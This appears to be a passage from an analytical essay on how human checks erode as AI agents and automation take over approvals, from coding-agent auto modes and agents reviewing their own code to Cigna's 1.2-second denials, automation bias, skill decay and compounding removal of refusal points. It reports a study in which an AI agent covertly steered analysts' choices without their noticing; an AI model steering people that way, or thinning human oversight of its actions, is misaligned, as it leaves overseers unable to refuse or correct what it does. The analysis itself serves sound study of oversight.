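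The gap between 39% and 3% is only suggestive, though. A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, which takes a different skill from noticing a dangerous command. Even early in their sessions, before they had seen many prompts, the testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands, so cutting the number of prompts would probably not be enough. The remaining prompts would also have to make the danger clearer, for example by showing which database the command would delete and whether a backup exists.

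A third group in the same experiment could settle much of this. In this group, the classifier would send flagged actions to a person instead of blocking them, with a plain description of what each would do. The full classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in the March tests, so the person would rarely see a false alarm. If people still approved most of the dangerous commands, the case for leaving people out would be much stronger.

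Anthropic still wants people to review some actions. The documentation lists a few that auto mode won't approve, including deletions in critical locations, and recommends manual approval for sensitive work. The August article advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). This fits the March warning about careful reviewers. But a developer now has to remember to switch modes before a risky change, and if she forgets, the agent goes ahead with only the classifier's review. The advice also assumes she will review better than the testers did.

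### When agents review agents' code

Automating one approval step can overload the next. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which another programmer traditionally reads before it is added. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, or 110 million, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026).

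At OpenAI, one team responded by making human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Over five months, OpenAI's agent, Codex, produced about a million lines of code, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human attention soon limited the team's speed, so the team moved almost all reviewing to other agents, and agents often merged their own changes. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* goes further, listing "zero human code reviews" as one of the team's two core constraints.

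Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this would be irresponsible for a team with low output. The argument is reasonable for his own team, since a bug in an internal product annoys some colleagues until an agent fixes it. It is much weaker for actions that nobody can reverse, such as a payment to the militia, however much code the team produces.

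Lopopolo also writes that humans "always remain in the loop", working at a different layer of abstraction, where they set priorities, turn users' feedback into requirements and check the results. That is a fair description of how the product is built, but many code changes are approved with no human involved. DiNapoli complained about this ambiguity over which process "the loop" refers to.

Most companies haven't gone as far. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written, but 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before it went into the codebase.

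Manual review can be fairly shallow, though. In the survey, 58% of respondents said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how far the effects of a change might spread, so many reviewers have the authority to refuse a change but lack the information to decide whether they should.

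Records of what reviewers did are less reassuring than the survey. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) analysed 77,949 merged pull requests. In repositories that teams share, one in three was merged without anyone's approval. Of the human approvals, 62% contained no text, and reviewers had requested changes on only one merged pull request in 23. Reviewsaur sells a product meant to make people read code before approving it, so it benefits from alarming figures. A reviewer may also read the code carefully and approve it without writing anything. The share of approvals without text has risen by 8.5 percentage points in the same repositories since early 2022, which suggests that AI made an existing habit worse.

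These figures support the local argument, because an AI reviewer that reads every line will probably catch more bugs than a person who skims. On that reasoning, CodeRabbit releases most low-risk changes to its own code without human review. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, would still have an engineer who knows the relevant part of the system review changes to payments, access rules and databases. This is close to the design that Anthropic's experiment left out, which has only a few approvals, placed where errors would do the most harm. It depends on someone sorting the changes correctly, but 68% of respondents said reviewers didn't consistently know which ones needed a closer look.

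Code review also lets another person learn what the software does. Suppose a manager wants a billing program to add a small hidden fee. With human programmers, at least the author and the reviewer would find out, and either could object. If one agent writes the code and another approves it, the manager may be the only person who knows. The survey asked who would be accountable if agents wrote and reviewed the code and an automated system merged it. Nearly half of respondents chose the person who had requested the change, and 14% chose whoever had approved it. Holding the manager responsible afterwards is useful, but it doesn't give anyone else a chance to refuse to add the fee.

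### Fewer people per piece of research

AI companies use these tools to build their next models. The engineers needed to retrain a model to be less scrupulous could refuse, so it matters how many of them would know what the training run was for.

In Anthropic's own study of its workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that in engineering and research, reading everything an employee's agents produced in a week would take 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents and by having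 some agents review the work of others.

The usual reasons for removing a human step apply to approvals in AI coding tools. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for human input accounts for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. According to the Korean summary, engineers had no more need to delete or reverse agents' code than people's code, although the employees who adopted agents were not a random sample. A manager who looked only at errors and delays would have good grounds for requiring fewer approvals.

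Anthropic tripled in size over the past year and its number of technical jobs is still growing, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻. But about a third of its machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, and the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Each piece of work now has fewer people on it. Anthropic's internal employment report describes the staff as "a thin layer atop a growing contingent of AI agents", in a passage that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) quotes. Outside researchers have questioned Anthropic's motives for the report, since the company may soon list on the stock market and benefits from making its agents look productive.

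A smaller group could still object effectively. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, which might favour people who are readier to say no. A company may also find it harder to ignore an engineer who directs twenty agents than one of twenty junior programmers. But an employee who has read only a fraction of what her agents wrote may not know about an experiment she would want to refuse.

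She may also leave more of the decisions to the agents than she realises. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Each main choice had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. On the analytical choices, they went with the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would have given 50%.

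Both options were reasonable, so a test of accuracy would have shown no error in following the agent. Yet the agent's randomly assigned preferences determined most of the analysis. More than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. A colleague checking the other justifications would have seen no sign that an agent had influenced the decision.

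## How a human check stops working while it is still there

A certifying officer can lose her power to refuse without anyone changing her job description. Suppose the treasury gives her software that marks each voucher green or red. In the first month she reads the green ones too and finds nothing wrong, so by the end of the year she only glances at them. Her manager sees the queue moving well and sends her the vouchers from two more offices. She now has about a minute for each, so she stops opening the contracts, and after a few years she has forgotten what items like generators should cost. Meanwhile, the treasury has introduced a form that requires her to justify overruling a green mark to her superior, while approving takes one click. She still signs every voucher, but she has become a nominal checkpoint.

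The steps needn't come in this order, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

### Attention and trust

Watching for something that rarely happens is difficult even for people who are trying. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour, which psychologists call a loss of vigilance. A reviewer whose software is nearly always right also sees few bad cases, and she has another reason to relax because the software seems to catch the errors already.

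In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had eighty students track a target in a simulated flying task while watching a set of gauges. Half the students also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and signalled when to act. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

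*Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides automation bias into errors of omission, where people miss what the aid didn't flag, and errors of commission, where they follow its bad advice. An officer who approves a fraudulent voucher because it is green rather than flagged makes an error of omission.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and explained the findings mainly in terms of attention. People with several things to do stop attending to whatever the machine appears to be covering. This is sensible most of the time, which helps explain why the habit is hard to break. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it.

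Judging by later studies, the students' error rates are probably too pessimistic for an experienced officer who cares about the result and has time to check, although few overloaded reviewers have that time. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. Studies of experts doing something like their real work found a much weaker effect or none. Trust in a tool doesn't always grow, either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their old ways.

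Making people decide before they see the machine's answer is one remedy that has worked. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that this and similar measures reduced over-reliance on an AI system more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer who asks staff which version they prefer may well discard the useful one. Explanations can even increase over-reliance. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, they help when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with working out one's own.

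### Seconds per case

Deciding first takes time. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. If an independent decision takes five minutes, she can make 96 a day and must pass the other 304 cases unread. If each refusal also needs a ten-minute written justification, writing it takes as long as reviewing about eight cases at 72 seconds each, so even a conscientious reviewer would start to limit how often she objects.

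The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Little depended on the labels, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far a professional would go to avoid filling in a form. But it suggests that an organisation can reduce refusals without openly discouraging them, by making approval easier than refusal.

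Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, expect overloaded military reviewers to improvise. Reviewers may approve decisions in bundles, defer to the machine, or change its settings without permission so that fewer cases reach them. A reviewer who bundles is formally in the loop but doesn't know what she is approving. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons which decide without human approval are probably inevitable in high-intensity war, because human reviewers will either slow everything down or only pretend to be in control. Their argument is persuasive where an enemy sets the pace, but in an office the pace is usually set by a manager, who could choose a slower one.

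### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a bulk review system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The system, called PxDx, checks whether a patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the test or procedure acceptable. If it isn't, a Cigna doctor signs a denial of payment. The doctor is therefore a human check on denials and can refuse to sign them.

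According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors didn't open patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, describing batches of fifty that took ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

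One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At 72 seconds each, it would have taken her 2,420 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Cigna would have needed about 19 doctors doing nothing else for the two months to spend 72 seconds on each of the 300,000 denials.

Alan Muney, who helped develop PxDx, told ProPublica that it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims than to have someone review them, so the system did not replace careful review. The cost of a human check had protected patients, because denying a $350 blood test would have cost Cigna about as much as paying for it. Once a denial cost almost nothing, patients lost that protection, even though a doctor still signed. The doctors also had little chance to learn from mistakes, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

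Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review comes after treatment, so nobody is refused care. In a later statement, quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna added that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". Reviewing claims after treatment does reduce the harm, although some patients still get a bill. How much the doctor checked is the same whether or not a matching list counts as an algorithm.

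Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. At this stage he had to treat their allegations about PxDx as true, so he didn't decide how Cigna's doctors had actually worked. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) says that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this contradicts the plain language of the plan. Drozd also wrote that, on the facts alleged, doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds could not even oversee the algorithm.

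Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. He also removed three patients from the rest of the case, because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx hadn't handled their insurance claims. He allowed the patients to amend their complaint on both points. Cigna (2025) then formally denied the allegations. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They planned to ask the court in October to let them represent a wider class of patients, and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

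State legislators have moved faster. California already had a rule that only a competent, licensed professional could deny care as medically unnecessary, and the patients accuse Cigna of breaking it. A 2024 law, SB 1120, also bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, including in reviews after treatment, according to DLA Piper (2024). Four more states passed laws on AI denials in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), and *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, from Becker's, lists seven more. The federal government is moving the other way. In January 2026 it began a pilot in six states that brings private technology companies into Medicare's coverage decisions, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Can AI Replace Doctors* (2026).

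Several of the state laws, including Nebraska's, prohibit using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial. An insurer could try to comply by having a doctor just click to approve denials. Arizona has a stricter law, which the American Medical Association describes as requiring a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment. But a signed form doesn't show a regulator whether the doctor used judgment, so numbers may be more useful. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that Maryland now requires insurers to report their denials every quarter and lets the insurance commissioner investigate significant increases. A count of denials would have shown that something had changed at Cigna, but only the time per case would have shown how little reviewing the doctors were doing.

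### Skill and the ironies of automation

A reviewer with plenty of time can still fail if she no longer knows how to do the work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. They ask the operator to monitor a machine they installed because it does the job better than she does. They also expect her to take over when it fails, which is when the work is hardest, even though she no longer gets the daily practice that kept her good at it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

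Some clinical evidence now suggests that people lose skill when automation reduces their practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. The study doesn't prove that they lost skill, because the patients may also have changed, or the doctors may have tried less hard without the AI. Pilots who rely on cockpit automation retain their hand control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. If reviewers are similar, an officer might still handle vouchers fluently after she has lost the ability to judge them.

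Gan and Gan also show mathematically why an organisation might let skill decline with its eyes open. In their model, a team looks for one specified kind of error, using evidence from three independent sources: what anyone could see (*B*), trained human skill (*K*) and an automatic checker (*C*). If the team accepts false alarms on 5% of good cases, its chance of catching an error is

Φ(√(*B* + *K* + *C*) − 1.645),

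where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training, and new skill counts only from the next period. The checker sometimes breaks down, and everyone knows when it has. The organisation foresees all this and minimises its total costs, including the full harm from missed errors, so neither carelessness nor indifference drives the result.

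In their main numerical example, *B* is 0.25 and 15% of skill fades each period. The organisation keeps these amounts of skill after the checker has worked for a long time:

| Checker | Skill kept (*K*) | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*C* = 2.25) | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium (*C* = 6.25) | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
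| Strong (*C* = 16) | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

While the strong checker is running, raising skill (*K*) from 0.48 to 5.12 would increase detection only from 99.3% to about 99.9%. Few managers would pay for a tenfold increase in skill for so small a gain. When the checker fails, the same increase would raise detection from 21.5% to 75%. The organisation rebuilds skill once the failure begins, but by then it has already let errors through.

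The strong checker is still the better purchase on average. Over a long period that includes breakdowns, an organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% with the weak checker. Minimising expected losses therefore won't produce officers who can manage without the software, so a treasury that wants them has to make that a separate requirement. In the example, guaranteeing 50% detection at all times raises the strong checker's optimised cost by about 15%.

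Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration, so they don't predict how far any real team's skill would fall. The general result depends only on a better checker making extra human skill less valuable while the checker is working. In their model, this condition holds if the team tolerates false alarms on more than about 2.3% of good cases, or if the checker and the basic evidence alone would catch at least half the errors. It can fail if a tool makes expertise more useful, as a good scanner might for a radiologist. The model also leaves out automation bias, and it covers mistakes that arrive at random, so it doesn't apply to a minister who chooses when to send his order.

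### Blame without control

When a human check that exists in name only fails, the person assigned to it is often the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, but a light on their panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

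A later case is less clear-cut. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but also faulted Uber's supervision of its drivers and its failure to deal with their complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have braked, so she had some control. But Uber had left her alone for hours to watch for rare events, a task that Mackworth's volunteers began to do worse after thirty minutes.

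Blame can extend beyond the last person in the process. Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's name, but the patients in California sued the company. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) expects military rules that hold commanders and operators responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, much as they are when ships run aground. Such rules are fair to a commander who chose to use the system and understood its limits, but much less fair to an operator who had a few seconds to decide and couldn't check what her screen showed.

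Responsibility can also make a check better. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer automation errors. This supports the US law that makes a certifying officer repay illegal payments, but that support depends on her being able to examine them. If she had four seconds for each voucher, she would owe the money for a fraud she had no chance of noticing. She could protect herself by refusing to certify anything she hadn't read, but she would then appear as the slowest officer on a scorecard like Cigna's.

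## How separate removals add up

Losing one certifying officer does little harm if nine other people can still stop the same payment, but a great deal if she was the last person who could. So when managers take people out of a process one at a time, each removal does more harm than the one before, even if it looks like the same change.

### The arithmetic

Suppose *n* people handle a harmful order in turn, and each refuses it with probability *r*, whatever the others do. The order goes through only if all of them let it pass, which happens with probability

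(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Removing one of them adds *r*(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹ to that probability. The table uses *r* = 0.3 as an illustration, because measured refusal rates range from almost 0 to almost 1.

| People who can refuse | Harmful orders that get through | Added by removing one more person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 16.8% | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 49% | 21 points |
| 1 | 70% | 30 points |

The last removal costs about 25 times as much as the first.

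People also stop orders they should have passed. If each of the ten wrongly blocks 1% of good orders, together they block 9.6%. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, built the general model of this trade-off, in which people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the way an organisation arranges them determines how their errors combine. They extended it to chains of any length in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). If the checks cost nothing to run, their formula for the best number of people in the chain is

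*n* = ln(β × ln *p*₂ / ln *p*₁) / ln(*p*₁ / *p*₂).

Here *p*₁ is the chance that one person approves a good order, and *p*₂ is the chance that she approves a bad one. β is the total loss from bad orders divided by the total gain from good ones, if nobody screened them.

Suppose *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.7, as above, and one order in a thousand is harmful. If a harmful order does 1,000 times as much damage as a good order does good, the best number of people is ten. If it does 100 times as much damage, the best number is four, and below about 33 times the organisation does best with no checks. Two managers who differ only in their estimates of the harm, by a factor of ten, could therefore disagree about whether to keep six of the ten people. Accounting for salaries and delays lowers the best number further.

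Sah and Stiglitz assume that people in the organisation want the same thing and differ only in judgment, so their model covers mistakes. A minister who wants to pay the militia would count every refusal as an error and conclude that the best number of people to involve is zero.

A chain of people also protects people from a harmful order only if each refusal is final. Sah and Stiglitz describe the opposite arrangement, which they call a polyarchy, where a project goes ahead as soon as any one person accepts it. Adding people then makes a harmful order more likely to succeed. Even if nine in ten officials would refuse, a ruler who can try ten of them has a 65% chance of finding one who won't, as Nixon did on his third attempt.

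### Checks that fail together

The formula for the chain also assumes that people decide independently. In a common-cause failure, a single fault defeats several checks at once. Suppose all ten people rely on one data feed, and in 20% of cases it is false and deceives them all. Then 22.3% of harmful orders get through instead of 2.8%. Doubling the staff to twenty only lowers this to 20.1%, while giving one of the original ten her own source of information would lower it to 16.3%.

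Checks can also overlap partially, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bad cases on average. If their misses were unrelated, 9% of bad cases would get past both. But if each misses half of the difficult cases and a tenth of the easy ones, and the two kinds are equally common, 13% get past both. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) expresses the difference as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. He cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written by different people to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

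Ghanem worries that companies now use one family of AI models to write software, defend it and test it. Engineering standards treat two organisations as independent if they have separate staff, management and money, but both may license the same model and share its blind spots. Nobody has yet measured these shared blind spots directly across all three roles, as he acknowledges, though studies of pairs of AI systems support his concern. If he is right, an organisation that replaces five people with five copies of one model still has five steps, but may have little more than one check on mistakes.

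### Why careful people keep removing checks

Someone who knew these figures would remove a few people from the chain of ten and then stop. Organisations sometimes go much further, so the growing downside must be hard to see, or something must outweigh it.

Teams often assume that other teams' checks are still in place. Suppose ten managers each consider removing a different one of the ten people, and each assumes the other nine will stay. Each manager expects to let through another 1.2% of harmful orders, which adds up to about 12% across all ten. If all ten go ahead, the share of harmful orders that get through rises from 2.8% to 100%.

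Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents for decades, thought this was a general weakness of layered protection. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he explained that breaking one of several defences has no immediate visible effect, so it may go unnoticed. How far one person can safely cut corners then depends on which corners people in other departments have already cut. He expected such defences to decay wherever the pressure to save money was strong.

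The people who remain may also rely on each other. If ten officials each assume that somebody else is reading the file, and each refuses only 5% of harmful orders, about 60% of those orders get through. If one official knows she is alone and refuses half of them, 50% get through. This is a good argument for removing some officials, but it depends on the last official knowing that she is the last and having time to act on it.

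Managers also tend to compare a change with last year's arrangement instead of the original one. With *r* = 0.3, each removal multiplies the share of harmful orders that get through by 1.43. A reviewer who accepts any change that multiplies the current risk by less than 1.5 would approve all ten removals.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar in the NASA decisions that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which killed seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. Engineers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable, and then used it as the standard for judging later damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and stressed that most of the people involved were following NASA's rules.

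The benefit of removing a person can rise along with the danger, because a process runs no faster than its slowest step. If each voucher must pass through five officials who can each handle 100 a day, replacing four of them with software that can handle a million still leaves the office at 100. The office gets the speed it has already paid for only when it replaces the fifth, so the most dangerous removal may also have the best business case.

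Removals are harder to reverse than to make, so an organisation that notices a mistake may be unable to correct it. By the time somebody wants the certifying officer back, she may have retired, and her successor may never have learned to check a contract. Skills can start to decline even before the machine arrives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people and firms have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to take it over.

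Experience doesn't correct the mistake quickly either, because wrongful orders are rare. Suppose an office has a 5% chance of receiving one each year, and its only remaining official would let through 70% of them. The office still has about a 90% chance of seeing no harm over the next three years, and the manager who removed the other officials could then cite those years as evidence that the removals were safe.

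In many organisations, nobody has the job of counting the checks that remain. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sailed with its bow doors open and capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to decisions about the ship's equipment, the berths, the cargo, passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. People in different departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to run their own part economically, and it was hard for any of them to see how the decisions combined.

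Even someone who tried to count might rely on an outdated rulebook. Scott Snook, who studied how US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, called the slow separation of practice from rules "practical drift". According to Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*, he found that workers adopt workarounds because following every rule would make the job impossible. This becomes dangerous when they don't tell headquarters, which keeps planning as if the original checks were in place.

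Rasmussen combined several of these pressures in one model. An organisation can work in many ways, but it has to avoid bankruptcy, overloaded staff and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to avoid overload. Both tend to move the organisation towards an accident, and the point where work becomes unsafe is much harder to see than a budget deficit. Safety campaigns counter this, but only while someone keeps them up.

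Safety researchers use the term "drift" for this slow movement towards danger through steps that each seem normal. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces drift. The simulation is good evidence that Rasmussen's account is coherent, but weak evidence that real organisations behave this way, because the modellers built in the pressures he describes.

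### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The fault was in the jackscrew, a large screw in the tail that turns inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, which keeps the plane level. The nut's threads had worn away for lack of grease.

Mechanics protected the nut by greasing the assembly and, at longer intervals, measuring how far the nut had worn. In 1985 Alaska greased the assembly every 700 flight hours. Over the next eleven years the airline lengthened the interval step by step to eight months, or about 2,550 hours. By then it was measuring the wear only every thirty months. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, accepted the extensions.

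The two checks depended on each other. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, engineers assumed that the nut would wear at a steady rate if mechanics greased it properly. They also assumed that mechanics would find a worn assembly when they measured it, so the safety analysis didn't consider what would happen if the threads wore away completely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (2003) that greasing less often made a missed or poor greasing more likely to cause excessive wear, and that measuring less often let the wear continue until the nut failed. With an eight-month interval, missing one greasing left the nut without fresh grease for sixteen months, more than half the time between two measurements.

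The maintenance failures began during a heavy check at Oakland in September 1997, according to Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *From C-Check to Tragedy*. A mechanic there nearly stopped the plane from flying by finding that the nut had reached the wear limit and calling for a replacement. But a later shift measured the nut again, got a lower figure and returned the plane to service. The next measurement was due in March 2000, two months after the crash.

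The FAA describes such extensions as normal industry practice and says Alaska's were not considered unusual. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker made the crash a leading example in his book *Drift into Failure* (2011), because each interval was a modest step from one that people had already accepted. Together, these steps made the last greasing interval more than three and a half times as long as the first. The case involved no automation, but the mechanics could ground a plane, and the airline had kept the check while giving them fewer occasions to do so.

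### Six changes to one process

The same thing can happen with automation. In this invented example, a country lets the police disconnect phone numbers that criminals use for fraud. Six people handle each request, and any of them can stop it: a police analyst, a prosecutor, a duty officer at the telecoms regulator, a phone company lawyer, the company's network manager and the technician who enters the command. Over eight years, six managers each make one change. The last column again uses *r* = 0.3 and assumes that a request can be stopped only at the remaining refusal points.

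| Change | Reason | Steps that wait for a person | Refusal points | Harmful orders that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original process | | 6 | 6 | 11.8% |
| Software compiles the list of numbers instead of the analyst | Fraud reports have tripled | 5 | 5 | 16.8% |
| The prosecutor approves a rule once a year instead of each request | She was approving 98% of requests | 4 | 4 | 24.0% |
| The duty officer sees a risk score instead of the file | Files run to forty pages | 4 | 3 | 34.3% |
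| The lawyer has an hour to object before the request goes ahead | Victims are losing money overnight | 3 | 2 | 49.0% |
| The technician takes over the network manager's decision | The two nearly always agreed | 2 | 1 | 70.0% |
| Software enters the command, and the technician can only reverse it later | Typing errors were cutting off the wrong people | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Each change does some good. Fraudsters lose their phones within hours instead of overnight, and fewer innocent customers lose theirs because of typing errors. The lawyer might also catch some bad requests in her hour, so the figures are slightly pessimistic.

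Suppose the prosecutor's rule covers any phone that the police system links to a crime. Before an election, the interior minister declares a protest illegal and has the system link the 40,000 attendees' phones to that crime. The duty officer sees a list of high risk scores and signs it. The regulator can then truthfully tell a court that a person approved every disconnection.

Automating the command added 30 percentage points because it came last. If the company had done it first, it would have added only five, so blaming the last manager alone would be unfair.

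### Measuring the total

Researchers at the Spanish bank Santander's AI laboratory have proposed a warning for processes like this. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, define "automation debt" by the share of a process's time that belongs to fully automated tasks:

ρ = minutes in automated tasks / minutes in all tasks.

A process triggers a warning when ρ, the automated share of the process, reaches 0.80, unless regulation requires a human at one of its steps. In the paper's example, a loan application has five tasks of equal length: digitising documents, verifying identity, fetching a credit record, scoring the application and generating an offer. Each task might be safe to automate when assessed separately, but automating all five gives ρ = 1.00 and triggers a warning. If the law requires a person to supervise the scoring, ρ falls to 0.80, which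 still reaches the threshold, but the legal requirement cancels the warning.

Using the measure at least requires someone to look at the whole process, but it would not reveal the problem in the phone example. If the six tasks take equal time, and the duty officer's and lawyer's tasks count as partly human, ρ is only 0.67, although nobody can stop a disconnection. Counting the lawyer's task as automated would raise ρ to 0.83, but a law requiring the duty officer's signature would then cancel the warning. Weighting tasks by time is also a problem, because an hour of copying figures counts sixty times as much as a one-minute signature that releases the money.

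Counting refusal points would be better but takes more work, because someone has to judge whether each person could really stop the action. Another part of the Santander method, which scores the risk of automating a particular role, is closer to what a careful reviewer needs. It counts the automated systems that depend on that role, so the case for keeping a person there can grow stronger as the systems around her are automated. The laboratory's own experts chose the weights and thresholds, and a study comparing the method with past automation decisions has no results yet.

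### The same argument for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies. They say that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to run. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who may refuse orders. If AI can do the work better, companies and countries that keep relying on people will lose out to competitors that don't. Humans could then lose their influence without any ruler or AI system plotting to take it, a process the researchers call gradual disempowerment.

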